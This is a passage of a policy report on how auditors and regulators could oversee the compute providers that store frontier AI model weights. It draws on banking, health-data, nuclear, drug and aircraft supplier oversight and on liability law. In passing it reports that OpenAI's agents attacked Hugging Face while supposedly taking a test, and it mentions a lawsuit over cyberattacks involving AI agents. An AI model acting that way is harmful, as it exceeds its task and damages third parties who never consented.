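The government also designates individual legal entities, not whole corporate groups, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*. The designated Amazon company serves Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so Anthropic, an American company, may well have its contract with a different part of Amazon.

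| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Bank Service Company Act | DORA | Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 |
| Suppliers it reaches | Companies that perform services for banks | 19 designated suppliers | Nine designated suppliers |
| Who oversees them | Bank regulators | European Banking Authority, with joint teams | Three regulators together |
| Oversight of cloud companies so far | Federal Reserve visit to Amazon in 2019, with more staff planned | Teams in place by the end of 2025; no enforcement by July 2026 | First four designations in July 2026 |

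### Would this work for AI?

DORA's contract rules could support a frontier AI audit only if the audit right belonged to the auditor or a public authority, and the developer could not waive it. A bank uses its audit right under DORA to find out whether its supplier is reliable, and its supervisor wants to know the same thing. In compute accounting, the auditor needs the supplier's records to check the customer. If the law gave Anthropic an audit right over Amazon, Anthropic might use it to inspect Amazon's guards, but would have no reason to use it to prove that Anthropic had left 5,000 chips off its own list.

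Financial supervisors also ask different questions, such as whether payments will keep working when a data centre fails. Arendt's *ESAs release guide on DORA oversight of critical third-party providers* describes the targets of EU oversight as suppliers whose failure or disruption could seriously affect the financial sector. In 2025, system failures accounted for about 51% of major incidents and cybersecurity for about 10%, which fits this emphasis.

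An examiner visiting a data centre that serves a bank and also stores Claude's weights would probably check the backup power, the emergency plans, the list of subcontractors and perhaps who can enter the server hall. The last two would help Anthropic's auditor a good deal. But the examiner wouldn't count the chips assigned to Anthropic or ask whether Anthropic had used them to train a model last month, because the answer wouldn't affect anyone's payments.

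The aims of keeping a service running and protecting model weights from theft can conflict. Form3 told The Paypers that it runs its payment service on several clouds at once, so that payments continue if one fails. That should satisfy a supervisor concerned with continuity, but if an AI developer did the same, every extra cloud that held its weights would be another place from which somebody could steal them.

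If an EU examination team found something useful about Amazon's physical security, Anthropic's auditor probably couldn't read it. The EU authorities could agree to share confidential information with British regulators only after establishing that those regulators protect such information to an equivalent standard. A private auditor is unlikely to get easier terms. The auditor could ask Amazon whether it had received a recommendation about access to server halls, but Amazon could decline to answer.

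It also matters that supervisors had power over banks long before they tried to oversee cloud companies such as Amazon. They knew who the banks were, banks had to tell them about their suppliers, and a bank that ignored them risked its licence. No authority licenses frontier AI developers. The closest thing is the European Commission's recent power to demand information from developers and fine them. In the US, a regulator of compute providers would have only state laws with small fines to build on, such as the one in Illinois.

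An authority could inspect AI developers' suppliers without the developers needing licences. Congress could pass a law on data centres, and President Biden's order on reporting large clusters didn't depend on licensing anybody. But somebody has to act on what the inspectors find. When a cloud company ignores a recommendation about a bank's service, the supervisor can put pressure on the bank. Telling Anthropic to leave Amazon would be far more drastic, and an authority with no power over the developer couldn't even threaten to do it.

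The register of contracts would be much easier to copy. Illinois, for example, could add suppliers to the annual statement it will collect from large developers. This register would be less reliable than DORA's, because only a handful of developers would file one and a developer with a secret cluster would leave it out. Officials could partly make up for this by asking compute providers to list their large AI customers and checking those lists against the register. A match would at least reassure the auditor about ordinary cases.

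AI would also need a different designation test. Financial authorities look for suppliers that many important firms depend on. Colossus has very few tenants, so it might not be designated even if the most capable model were trained there. SpaceX and CoreWeave aren't among the nine companies on the British list, which makes sense for a list about banking. An AI authority could instead designate any site above a certain computing capacity, as Biden's order did, or any company that stores the weights of a frontier model.

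Delay is a bigger problem for AI than it was for banks. The EU took almost three years after passing DORA to designate suppliers, and the UK took about as long. OpenAI went from using one cloud company to at least four in not much more time. If an authority drew up a fixed list of AI's compute providers in 2026, much of the training might happen elsewhere by 2029. A rule that applied automatically above a threshold would at least not depend on someone updating the list.

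Finance offers a fairly good answer to the objection that wider audits blur responsibility. The EU and the UK both hold banks fully responsible for their choice of supplier, whatever the overseers do. The UK government adds that designating a supplier is not a judgement on its quality or security. An AI law could apply the same principles to Anthropic and its hosts, so that Anthropic couldn't use an inspection of the building as a defence if its weights were stolen.

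AI developers may also become critical third parties. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, said after the July designations that the government may one day need to consider designating specific AI firms. If the government designated Anthropic, the Bank of England could ask how Claude's service to British banks depends on Amazon. The Bank can already question Amazon about Amazon's own services to banks. Neither power would cover a cluster that Anthropic used only for training.

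## How do other industries audit critical suppliers?

Hospitals, nuclear plants, drug companies and aircraft manufacturers also depend on outside suppliers, and US regulators oversee each industry's suppliers differently. Some of these methods would transfer fairly easily to compute providers, but others rely on licences or technical standards that frontier AI doesn't have.

### Health data: duties for a company that can't read the records

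The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects patients' records in the US. Its rules apply to hospitals, doctors and insurers, and to their "business associates", companies that handle patients' records for them. A cloud company that stores a hospital's patient records is a business associate.

A cloud company that stores a hospital's records is a business associate under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, even if the hospital encrypts the records and keeps the only key. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the law, says encryption stops the company from reading the records but doesn't prevent malware from corrupting them, keep them available in an emergency, or keep intruders out of the building. The company also usually can't claim the exception for "conduits" such as the postal service, which covers only companies that transmit records,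 not those that store them, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Can a CSP be considered to be a "conduit"*.

The hospital and the cloud company can divide the work. For example, the hospital might check the identity of everyone who opens a record, while the cloud company controls who can use the administrative tools that manage its storage, memory and processors. HHS wants both companies to confirm the division in writing. The cloud company isn't responsible if only the hospital fails to do its part.

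A similar law for AI could cover every company that stores the weights of a frontier model. Amazon would be covered even if its servers keep its own employees out or confidential computing hides the weights from it. The written division of duties would also let an auditor see whether Anthropic or Amazon was supposed to control a particular administrator's account.

HIPAA's rule on reporting thefts would work less well for AI. If a thief copies encrypted records without the key, and the encryption meets HHS's standards, the cloud company doesn't have to tell the hospital. An AI law should probably require cloud companies to report the theft of model weights even when they're encrypted, because the developer would need to check whether the thief could get the key too. A computer also normally has to decrypt the weights to run a model, so encryption protects a stored backup better than a model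 that is answering requests.

### Who may inspect the hospital's cloud company?

HIPAA doesn't require a hospital's cloud provider to document its security practices for customers or let them audit it, according to guidance that HHS last reviewed in September 2026. A hospital can ask for these terms in its contract, just as Anthropic can ask Amazon for them. European data-protection law, by contrast, requires the contract to include an audit right.

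HHS has more power. It can review a cloud company's compliance and investigate complaints, and the company must cooperate. HHS used this authority against VPN Solutions, a small hosting company in Richmond, Virginia. In October 2021 the company discovered that ransomware had encrypted data on its server, including diagnoses, lab results and Social Security numbers. It reported the breach on behalf of twelve health-care customers.

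HHS concluded that VPN Solutions had failed to assess the risks to the records it held accurately and thoroughly. In November 2024 the company agreed to pay $90,000, or $7,500 for each of the twelve customers, without admitting liability. It also agreed to a one-year corrective plan:

1. List all the equipment, software and off-site storage that held patients' records.
2. Propose a method for assessing the risks, and wait for HHS to approve it.
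3. Carry out the assessment, including scans for weaknesses and attempts to break in.
4. Revise the assessment until HHS accepts it, then write and carry out a plan to reduce the risks.

The inventory would be the most useful part for an AI auditor. A regulator could order a compute provider to list every machine and storage site that held a developer's weights, and the auditor could compare that list with the developer's own. But HHS settled this case three years after the attack. Better security can still protect the patients whose records VPN Solutions holds now, but it can't recover stolen model weights.

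HHS has penalised several other business associates, one of which paid $2.3 million after a breach that affected more than six million people. HHS's list of cases goes back to 2008, and no title up to January 2025 names Amazon Web Services, Microsoft or Google, although some titles don't name any company. These three may have better security than VPN Solutions, but the list is weak evidence either way because HHS mostly opens these cases after a breach or a complaint.

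The HHS Office for Civil Rights ran routine audits of 166 hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations and 41 business associates in 2016 and 2017. The auditors checked only eight of the 180 requirements in the HIPAA rules, and none of the eight concerned physical or technical security, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program*. The inspectors concluded that this oversight hadn't been effective at improving cybersecurity. Axios' *HHS enforcement of health data privacy is lacking* (2024) adds that the Office for Civil Rights had run no audits since 2017 and had no established policy on when an audit should lead to a further review.

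Congress could give an agency authority over the data centres that store model weights and still learn nothing about who can enter them. The law would also have to fund regular inspections and, preferably, require them to cover both the building and the machines.

### Nuclear power: operators audit their suppliers and officials watch

Companies that operate nuclear plants in the US need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Most of their parts suppliers don't hold one, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. Operators' contracts require these suppliers to meet the quality criteria in Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations. Part 21, which requires companies to report defects, applies to the suppliers directly.

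Suppose an operator orders a pump for a reactor's emergency cooling system. The rules work roughly as follows:

1. The operator's contract requires the pump maker to run a quality programme that meets Appendix B.
2. The pump maker puts the same requirement in its contract with the foundry that casts the metal.
3. The operator audits the pump maker, or relies on an audit led by another operator.
4. The NRC may also inspect the pump maker, sometimes without warning.
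5. If the pump maker discovers a serious defect, it must report it under Part 21, even if its contract with the operator doesn't mention defects.

*10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50* legally requires nuclear operators to use flow-down clauses, which oblige contractors and subcontractors to have quality programmes "to the extent necessary". A similar rule could require Anthropic to put such a clause in its contract with Lambda, and Lambda to do the same with whoever owns the Texas building.

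Under the *Vendor Inspection Program Plan* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues a supplier a notice of violation for breaking a rule such as Part 21, or a notice of nonconformance for breaking a contract term based on Appendix B. In both cases, the NRC asks the supplier to explain the cause, describe the correction and give a completion date.

The notice of nonconformance could be very useful for AI because it lets an official check a promise that a supplier made to its customer. If Anthropic had an audit clause in its contract with Amazon but preferred not to use it, a public inspector could still check whether Amazon was keeping the contract. This would require a law giving the inspector access to Amazon's premises and a contract containing the right promises.

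The NRC also applies its rules against deliberate misconduct and its protections for employees who raise safety concerns directly to suppliers. An AI version of the employee protections would fill a gap in Illinois's new law, whose whistleblower protections don't cover an Amazon engineer who reports a problem with Anthropic's weights.

### What the inspectors do

Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) read a supplier's procedures and watch its staff design, build and test parts. Appendix B of the NRC's quality assurance rules has 18 criteria, covering subjects such as purchasing, records and the correction of mistakes. Under the NRC's inspection procedure, the lead inspector concentrates on the criteria most relevant to the supplier's work. The NRC gives priority to the parts that matter most for safety and to suppliers with a history of problems. It normally gives about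 30 days' notice but doesn't show the supplier its inspection plan.

A typical supplier inspection by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes 560 hours, including preparation and writing the report: 200 for the team leader and 120 for each of three colleagues. If an AI agency inspected 20 data centres a year at this rate, it would need 11,200 hours, or about six full-time inspectors. The NRC's most detailed inspections, which check a supplier's engineering design, take about 2,000 hours each, so 20 of those a year would need about 22 inspectors. A cluster of 100,000 chips could take longer to inspect than a pump factory, but an agency could make a reasonable start with a small staff.

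The US nuclear industry does most of its supplier auditing itself. In 1989 all the US nuclear utilities and several foreign ones formed the Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation (NUPIC), which organises joint audits of their suppliers. One utility leads each audit, and the team spends a full week at the supplier. Advice on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website encourages suppliers to download the audit checklist beforehand and test themselves against it. This should lead suppliers to fix honest mistakes before the audit, but it also gives a dishonest supplier time to prepare.

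Nuclear companies share audits, as banks do, but their regulator also observes some of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation (NUPIC) and Industry Interactions* explains that the NRC relies on the joint audits and sends staff to about two a year to make sure they remain an acceptable alternative to its own inspections. If the auditors ignore a possible violation, the NRC's staff raise it with the lead auditor. If the two sides still disagree about a finding, the NRC publishes the disagreement in a report.

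Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, which could revoke an audit firm's accreditation for poor work. It could start at low cost by watching a few audits in person. At a shared site such as Colossus, an observer could see whether the auditors tested the doors themselves or accepted SpaceX's description of them.

Nuclear audits are too infrequent for AI, however. *EB 16-28a*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, encourages utilities to audit suppliers every 36 months, as the rules allow. A pump design may hardly change in three years, but Anthropic could move into a cluster, train a model and leave before the next audit. The NRC sends inspectors between routine visits if it receives an allegation or a report of a defect. An AI agency could also send them whenever a developer moved unreleased weights to a new site.

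Nuclear inspections catch some problems, even at large companies. The NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* lists findings about how suppliers control the materials and services they buy, including a June 2024 report on Westinghouse, a well-known reactor company. Inspectors therefore check whether suppliers supervise their own suppliers, though the list can't show how many defects inspectors missed. The plant operator remains responsible for the plant's safety, regardless of who inspects the suppliers.

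### Medicines: officials inspect the contract factory

Drug companies often pay other companies to make their medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can inspect these contract manufacturers directly, without an audit clause or the drug company's consent. Its inspectors can examine the factory, the equipment and the production records for prescription drugs. The drug company can't transfer its responsibility for the medicine's quality to the contractor.

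The law also penalizes refusal. If a factory denies or delays an inspection, its drugs legally count as "adulterated" and nobody may sell them in the US, which hurts both the factory and its customer. A comparable AI law could stop a developer from selling a model trained at a site that had refused an inspection. If SpaceX turned an inspector away, Anthropic would have a strong reason to complain, and SpaceX would risk losing a customer.

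Such a ban would be a blunt penalty for a model that millions of people already used. It might work better as a condition for releasing the next one. It also wouldn't affect a model that the developer used only internally.

Official inspections don't prevent every failure. In 2021, workers at an Emergent BioSolutions factory in Baltimore contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, which the factory was also making. The batch was enough for up to 15 million doses. FDA inspectors then found serious problems with cleaning and training, and the government put Johnson & Johnson in charge of vaccine production there.

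The contamination was possible because two customers shared a building. In a data centre with several tenants, one tenant's staff or software could similarly reach another tenant's weights. An auditor who examined only Anthropic's part of Colossus could miss a weakness in the part that xAI uses.

### Aircraft: inspectors follow the parts

An aircraft manufacturer needs a production certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). To keep it, the manufacturer must make sure that parts from its suppliers match the approved design. It must also let the FAA inspect its quality system and products, including at a supplier's factory.

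This rule makes the manufacturer responsible for arranging access. If a supplier refused access, the manufacturer would breach its own duty. Under a similar rule for AI, Anthropic couldn't excuse a blocked inspection by telling the regulator that SpaceX had refused it. Anthropic would have to get SpaceX's agreement to inspections before it started using SpaceX's facilities, which is when Anthropic has the most bargaining power.

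A fault can arise when work passes between two companies. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 flown by Alaska Airlines. Spirit AeroSystems had built the fuselage and delivered it to Boeing with faulty rivets. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so the rivets could be repaired, and that somebody had closed it without the four bolts that should have held it in place. Boeing had made no record of who removed the panel.

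The FAA audited both companies in the following weeks and reported finding apparent failures to follow quality-control requirements at each. It also stopped Boeing from increasing production of the 737 MAX. This is a severe penalty for a company with thousands of orders, but much less severe than withdrawing its certificate.

An audit of Spirit alone would have found the bad rivets but not the missing bolts. Repairs in a data centre also involve more than one company. If a technician from the chip maker opens a server that belongs to SpaceX and holds Anthropic's weights, each company might assume that another is keeping the record. An auditor should pick a few repairs and ask each company for its account of them.

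### The four systems compared

| | Health data | Nuclear power | Medicines | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | HIPAA binds the supplier directly | Contracts impose Appendix B; Part 21 binds the supplier directly | Drug law binds the factory directly | The manufacturer's certificate requires it to control its suppliers |
| Who inspects | HHS; customers only if their contract allows it | Plant operators, often jointly; the NRC | The FDA | The manufacturer; the FAA |
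| What they may see | Evidence of compliance with the privacy and security rules | Design, manufacture, testing and quality records | The factory, its equipment and production records | Quality systems, parts and tests, including at suppliers |
| Main penalty | Payments and corrective plans | Notices that require a correction | A ban on selling the product | Limits on production, or loss of the certificate |
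| Record | $90,000 settlement with a hosting company; no audits from 2017 to at least November 2024 | Findings against large suppliers, including Westinghouse in 2024 | Inspectors found serious problems at a vaccine factory, but after a batch was ruined | Audits of Boeing and Spirit followed an accident |

### What would transfer to compute providers?

HIPAA's basic rule would be the easiest to copy. Whoever holds the sensitive material must protect it, even if they never look at it. It's fairly easy to establish who stores a set of weights, so lawmakers wouldn't have to wait for a technical definition of a safe data centre.

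A duty to report problems would also transfer well to cloud providers. Illinois law doesn't require Amazon to report an intruder near Claude's weights, but a rule like Part 21 could. The rule would need to define a serious intrusion, since a large cloud company presumably sees failed break-in attempts every day.

The lack of an agreed technical standard is a bigger obstacle for detailed inspections. An aircraft inspector can compare a part with an approved drawing, but there is no approved design for a data centre that would prevent a foreign spy agency from stealing model weights. Even the standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors are "nascent", according to Brundage and colleagues.

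Experience in other industries suggests that inspections can begin before a full standard exists. Appendix B's criteria are mostly about running an organisation well, such as keeping records and correcting mistakes, and most of them would make sense in a data centre. HIPAA's requirement for "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards is vague, but in the VPN Solutions case HHS didn't have to decide how strong the company's defences should have been, because the company hadn't assessed its risks properly. An inspector of AI providers could likewise begin by asking whether Amazon had worked out who could copy the weights, and what it had done about that risk.

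AI also lacks a licence that a regulator could withdraw. The NRC and the FAA have leverage over suppliers because the suppliers' customers need official permission to operate or build. An AI agency could get some leverage without licensing developers, through fines like those HHS uses or a sales ban like the FDA's. The government could also get leverage as a buyer. Brundage and colleagues want it to require audits when it buys AI, particularly for health and defence. A contract to supply Claude to the military could require an inspection of every data centre that would run it, and Amazon might then have to choose between admitting an inspector and losing the business.

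Government agencies could require audits in their purchasing contracts without new legislation, but those audits would cover only the models and data centres involved in the sale. For example, an inspection of the machines that run Claude for the military wouldn't reveal an unreported training run at another site.

None of the four systems would help much with that problem, because they check whether the supplier has made a sound part or protected its customer's data. For example, auditors don't ask a pump maker whether its customer is secretly running another reactor. To adapt these systems for compute accounting, a law would have to require compute providers to report how many chips each developer used and for how long. Inspectors could then check those figures against the meters and the racks.

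## Could liability make compute providers accept audits?

A company that may have to pay for an accident has a reason to look for possible causes beforehand. If courts could make Amazon pay for harm done with Claude, Amazon might welcome audits even if no contract or statute required them. But American courts have mostly refused to hold companies liable for what customers do with a general-purpose service, so a compute provider faces more legal risk from its own carelessness.

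People who discuss liability for AI seldom mention compute providers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI, partly because many parties share responsibility. It names developers, application builders, deployers and users, but not compute providers. Several US senators want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

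In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over cyberattacks and similar incidents involving AI agents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a California court for orders against the companies, not damages. It names Google and SpaceX as frontier AI companies and doesn't name Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave as defendants. No court has tested the allegations yet.

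### Helping a customer do wrong

A company that knowingly helps somebody commit a wrong can be liable for aiding and abetting. The leading American case is *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017, a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, and one victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for letting ISIS use their platforms. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that the companies would be liable only if they had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack. They had only failed to remove ISIS's accounts, and the family couldn't identify any duty to cut off such customers.

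The Court compared the platforms to phone and internet companies, which it generally doesn't blame for providing services "to the public writ large" (quoted in the Free Speech Center's *Twitter v. Taamneh*). SpaceX, however, negotiated the lease of Colossus with one tenant and set machines aside for it. Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023) points out that the Court left room for claims against a provider that supplies a routine service in an unusual way or sells unusually dangerous goods. A plaintiff could argue that a reserved cluster of 100,000 chips fits one of those descriptions.

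To decide whether help was substantial, the Court drew on six factors from an older case, *Halberstam v. Welch*. The right-hand column is an assessment of how they might apply to a compute provider.

| Factor | A company that leases a cluster to a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| Nature of the wrong | Could be very serious, such as an attack on a hospital |
| Amount of help | Large, since the model can't run without computers |
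| Presence at the time | Its machines are running, but its staff may notice nothing |
| Relationship with the wrongdoer | Close if the wrongdoer is the developer; distant if it is one of the developer's users |
| State of mind | Usually ignorance |
| Duration of the help | Months or years |

Several of these factors look bad for the provider, but the Court warned against weighing them separately. It criticised the lower court for focusing on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS instead of whether the companies had culpably joined in the attack. The provider's state of mind would therefore probably decide the case, which would probably help Amazon because it doesn't want Claude to attack anyone.

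Aiding and abetting also requires that the party being helped did something wrong. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they were supposed to be taking a test, so perhaps no human intended the attack. If OpenAI was only careless, it's hard to see how its cloud provider could have knowingly helped.

One case against a company that supplied cloud services has gone further. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Google and Character Technologies, which makes a chatbot app. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge cited the app maker's access to Google Cloud's "technical infrastructure" as support for the claim that Google took a substantial part in building the product. The judge also relied on the cloud services in allowing the aiding-and-abetting claim, according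 to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog.

However, the judge had to assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations were true. Google was also much more than a host, because two engineers had worked at Google on the technology that later became the basis of the app. The case is still a warning to Amazon and Google, which both own shares in Anthropic and do more than rent it machines.

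### Why warnings weren't enough in *Cox*

Copyright law became more favourable to suppliers in March 2026. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing pirated music. Their tracking company had sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years, and a jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). It held that a provider is liable for a customer's copyright infringement only if the provider intended its service to be used for infringement. The plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no other substantial use. Knowing that a customer infringes isn't enough. If a developer trained a model on pirated books using Amazon's chips,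 Amazon would presumably not be liable, even if the publishers had warned Amazon, because the chips have many lawful uses.

Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win, but for a different reason. They would have allowed the record companies to argue aiding and abetting, but would have rejected the argument because Cox knew which connection had been used to share the music, not who was using it. A compute provider whose data center has a single tenant would find it harder to use this defense, because it would know who the customer was, though often not what the customer was doing.

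Sotomayor also discussed a 2025 case in which Mexico sued American gun makers over guns that reached drug cartels. Mexico lost partly because the makers sold to distributors they didn't control, and Mexico hadn't shown that the makers knew which dealers supplied the cartels. A similar argument would protect companies further from the model. If Lambda leases a building and rents computing there to Anthropic, the landlord faces even less legal risk than Lambda from what Claude's users do.

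### The provider's own carelessness

In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. American courts generally don't impose a duty to control other people's behaviour unless there is a special relationship. Someone injured in an attack planned with Claude would therefore struggle to show that Amazon had a duty to prevent it.

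The plaintiff would have a better case if a thief had walked into an unlocked server hall and copied the weights, because the complaint would be about Amazon's own conduct. Amazon could still argue that it owed no duty to strangers, or that it couldn't have foreseen what the thief would do. These arguments are largely untested for model weights.

Recent verdicts show how plaintiffs can hold a company liable without blaming it for other people's actions. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 19-year-old who said she was addicted to social media. Batt (2026), in *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*, explains that the lawyers focused on the companies' own designs, such as endless scrolling, rather than on what users posted. A lawyer suing a compute provider would similarly focus on its locks and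 its administrators' powers.

Another route to liability is apparent agency, which makes a company liable for the actions of someone who reasonably seems to be acting on its behalf. Batt (2026) reports in *Trials Probe Tech Companies' Responsibility for Sexual Assaults and Abuse* that an Arizona jury used it in February 2026 to award $8.5 million against Uber to a passenger who said her driver had raped her. A business that buys Claude through Amazon's platform and deals only with Amazon could try the same argument against Amazon, but it would be weaker because business customers normally know that Anthropic makes Claude.

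Victims would also have difficulty proving their case. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) gives an example from health care, where patients can't tell whether a doctor broke a duty or part of an AI system malfunctioned. Similarly, a victim of stolen weights would need to know who had entered the server hall, and only the provider would have a log of that.

### What Europe changes

The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosting companies from liability for information they store for customers. A company loses this protection if it knows the information or activity is illegal and doesn't act promptly. In damages claims, awareness of facts that make the illegality obvious counts as knowledge. The protection also doesn't apply if the customer acts under the host's control, so SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not be protected when it hosts xAI's information.

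These rules fit a web page better than a model. Amazon stores Claude's weights for Anthropic, but it also runs the calculations that produce its answers. A court would have to decide whether harm came from stored information or from something else Amazon did.

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, victims have to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). Software, including AI systems, counts as a product even when customers use it through the cloud, so Claude is a product and Anthropic is its manufacturer.

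Renting out chips is a service, and the Directive doesn't cover services as such. But it treats a digital service as a component of a product if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls the connection between the two. Claude can't answer anyone without a server, so a victim could argue that Amazon's hosting is a component. Amazon could reply that the Directive excludes internet access, which products also need, and that the digital services it gives as examples are ones like traffic data for a satnav.

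The software that runs the cluster may be a more likely target for liability claims than the chips. Kiefer explains in *Software providers beware* that the maker of defective software built into a product is liable as the manufacturer of a component. But component makers have a defence if the fault lies in the design of the whole product. Amazon could probably use that defence if Claude gave dangerous medical advice because of how Anthropic had trained it. Amazon would be more exposed to liability if its own software had loaded the wrong version of the model or switched off a filter.

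The Directive would cover only part of the harm from a large disaster. People can claim compensation for injuries and for damage to their private property and data, but a company that lost money in a cyberattack couldn't. The Directive's rules on evidence may be more useful to an auditor. Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. A provider that might face such an order has a reason to keep good logs.

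### Who pays in the end

A contract can shift losses from one company to another. One way is an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Cloud customers commonly indemnify the provider against claims that third parties bring because of how the customer used the service. Another way is a cap, which limits how much one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year.

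Suppose a court orders Amazon to pay $1 billion for its part in harm done with Claude. If Anthropic has given Amazon a full indemnity and can afford to honour it, Amazon gets the money back. Amazon's only remaining financial reasons to want an audit are its reputation and the value of its shares in Anthropic. Anthropic has a stronger reason to want one, but it needs Amazon's consent.

A liability cap based on fees protects a provider less when the customer pays more. If a developer paid $5 million a month for a small cluster and thieves stole its weights there, a cap of one year's fees would limit its claim to $60 million. At SpaceX's original rent of $1.25 billion a month, the same cap would be $15 billion, which would hardly limit the claim. Cloud contracts often exclude lost profits too, and this could matter more than the cap, because lost profits would be much of a developer's loss if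 a rival obtained its model. CoreWeave redacted the liability limits in its contract with OpenAI.

These terms don't bind victims, who never signed the contract. Product Law Perspective (2026) says companies can't use contracts to exclude or limit their liability to injured people under the EU Directive. Several companies can also be jointly and severally liable for the same damage, according to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*. The victim can then collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company has to recover the others' shares. If Amazon had to pay a victim and the developer was bankrupt, the developer's indemnity would be worthless.

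### A $2 million audit

An example with invented numbers shows how much of an audit's cost a provider might recover through lower expected liability. Suppose a provider faces a 0.1% chance each year that somebody steals a model's weights from its data centre and does $10 billion of harm, and that the provider would have to pay for 10% of that harm. An annual audit costs $2 million and halves the chance of theft.

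| | Without an audit | With an audit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to everyone, per year | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Provider's expected share | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |

The audit is clearly worth $2 million a year to society, but the provider would spend that much to save only $0.5 million. Agreeing would cost it a net $1.5 million a year, so even a provider that calculates perfectly and cares only about money would have no reason to agree.

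The result depends on the chance of theft. If it were above 0.4% a year, an audit would save the provider enough to cover the audit's cost. If it were below 0.04%, the audit wouldn't be worth the money even to society. Between these figures, the audit would be worth its cost to society but not to the provider. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a theft precisely enough to be sure whether it is above or below either figure, so a provider that doesn't want an auditor can always choose a low estimate.

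It also matters who bears the other 90%. If the developer had to pay all of it, the audit would save the developer $4.5 million a year. The developer would then be willing to pay the $2 million, and a contract could solve the problem. But victims may be unable to prove their case, or the harm may exceed what the developer can pay. Much of the loss would then stay with people who have no say in whether an audit takes place.

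An audit that covered several tenants would cost less per tenant. If four developers in the same building each created a separate risk of the same size, and one $2 million audit halved all four risks, the provider would save $2 million and break even.

### Closing the gap

A law could impose a duty of care on compute providers, as health-privacy law already does on cloud companies that serve hospitals. American judges sometimes test for negligence by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Here the audit costs $2 million and prevents $5 million in expected harm, so a provider that owed a duty and skipped the audit would fail the test. But it would still skip the audit if the only consequence were a 0.1% chance of paying 10% of the damage, so the duty would need its own penalty. A $3 million fine for each year without an audit, with a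 50% chance that the regulator noticed, would be just enough to cover the difference between the audit's cost and the provider's expected liability.

Lawmakers could instead make the provider pay a larger share of the harm, and the audit would break even at a share of 40%. Joint and several liability could have the same effect without changing anyone's formal share. If there were a one-in-three chance that the developer couldn't pay its 90%, the provider would expect to pay 40% on average. But providers might respond by charging more, refusing smaller developers or demanding to see what every customer was doing.

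A safe harbour would protect a provider from some claims if it passed an audit. This protection can't be worth more than the liability it removes. In the example, full protection would save the provider $1 million a year, which is half the price of the audit. The savings would cover that price only if the provider's share were at least 20%. Victims would also lose their claims against the provider if the theft happened despite the audit.

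A safe harbour for compute providers that accept audits could fail because they have so little liability to escape. Congress had given internet providers a safe harbour from some copyright claims if they had a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. In *Cox*, the U.S. Supreme Court then ruled that serving known infringers didn't make a provider liable. Sotomayor argued that the safe harbour therefore no longer gave providers a reason to cut anyone off. Cox's own lawyer had conceded at the hearing that it would do nothing after such a ruling.

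Existing proposals mostly protect developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would shield participating developers from tort claims (claims for compensation outside a contract) when users misuse their models. It also suggests two weaker versions. Protection could stop above a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million, or a court could presume that the developer wasn't liable unless the victim proved otherwise. A compute provider with the $500 million version would not be protected in a $10 billion disaster, the kind it would worry about most.

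Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection from liability in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection is strongest when users deliberately misuse a model in ways that even the best precautions couldn't have stopped. They are more sympathetic to protecting auditors, who might otherwise turn down the riskiest companies. An auditor paid $2 million could hardly cover even 1% of a $10 billion loss. But they don't want cases where neither the auditor nor the company is liable.

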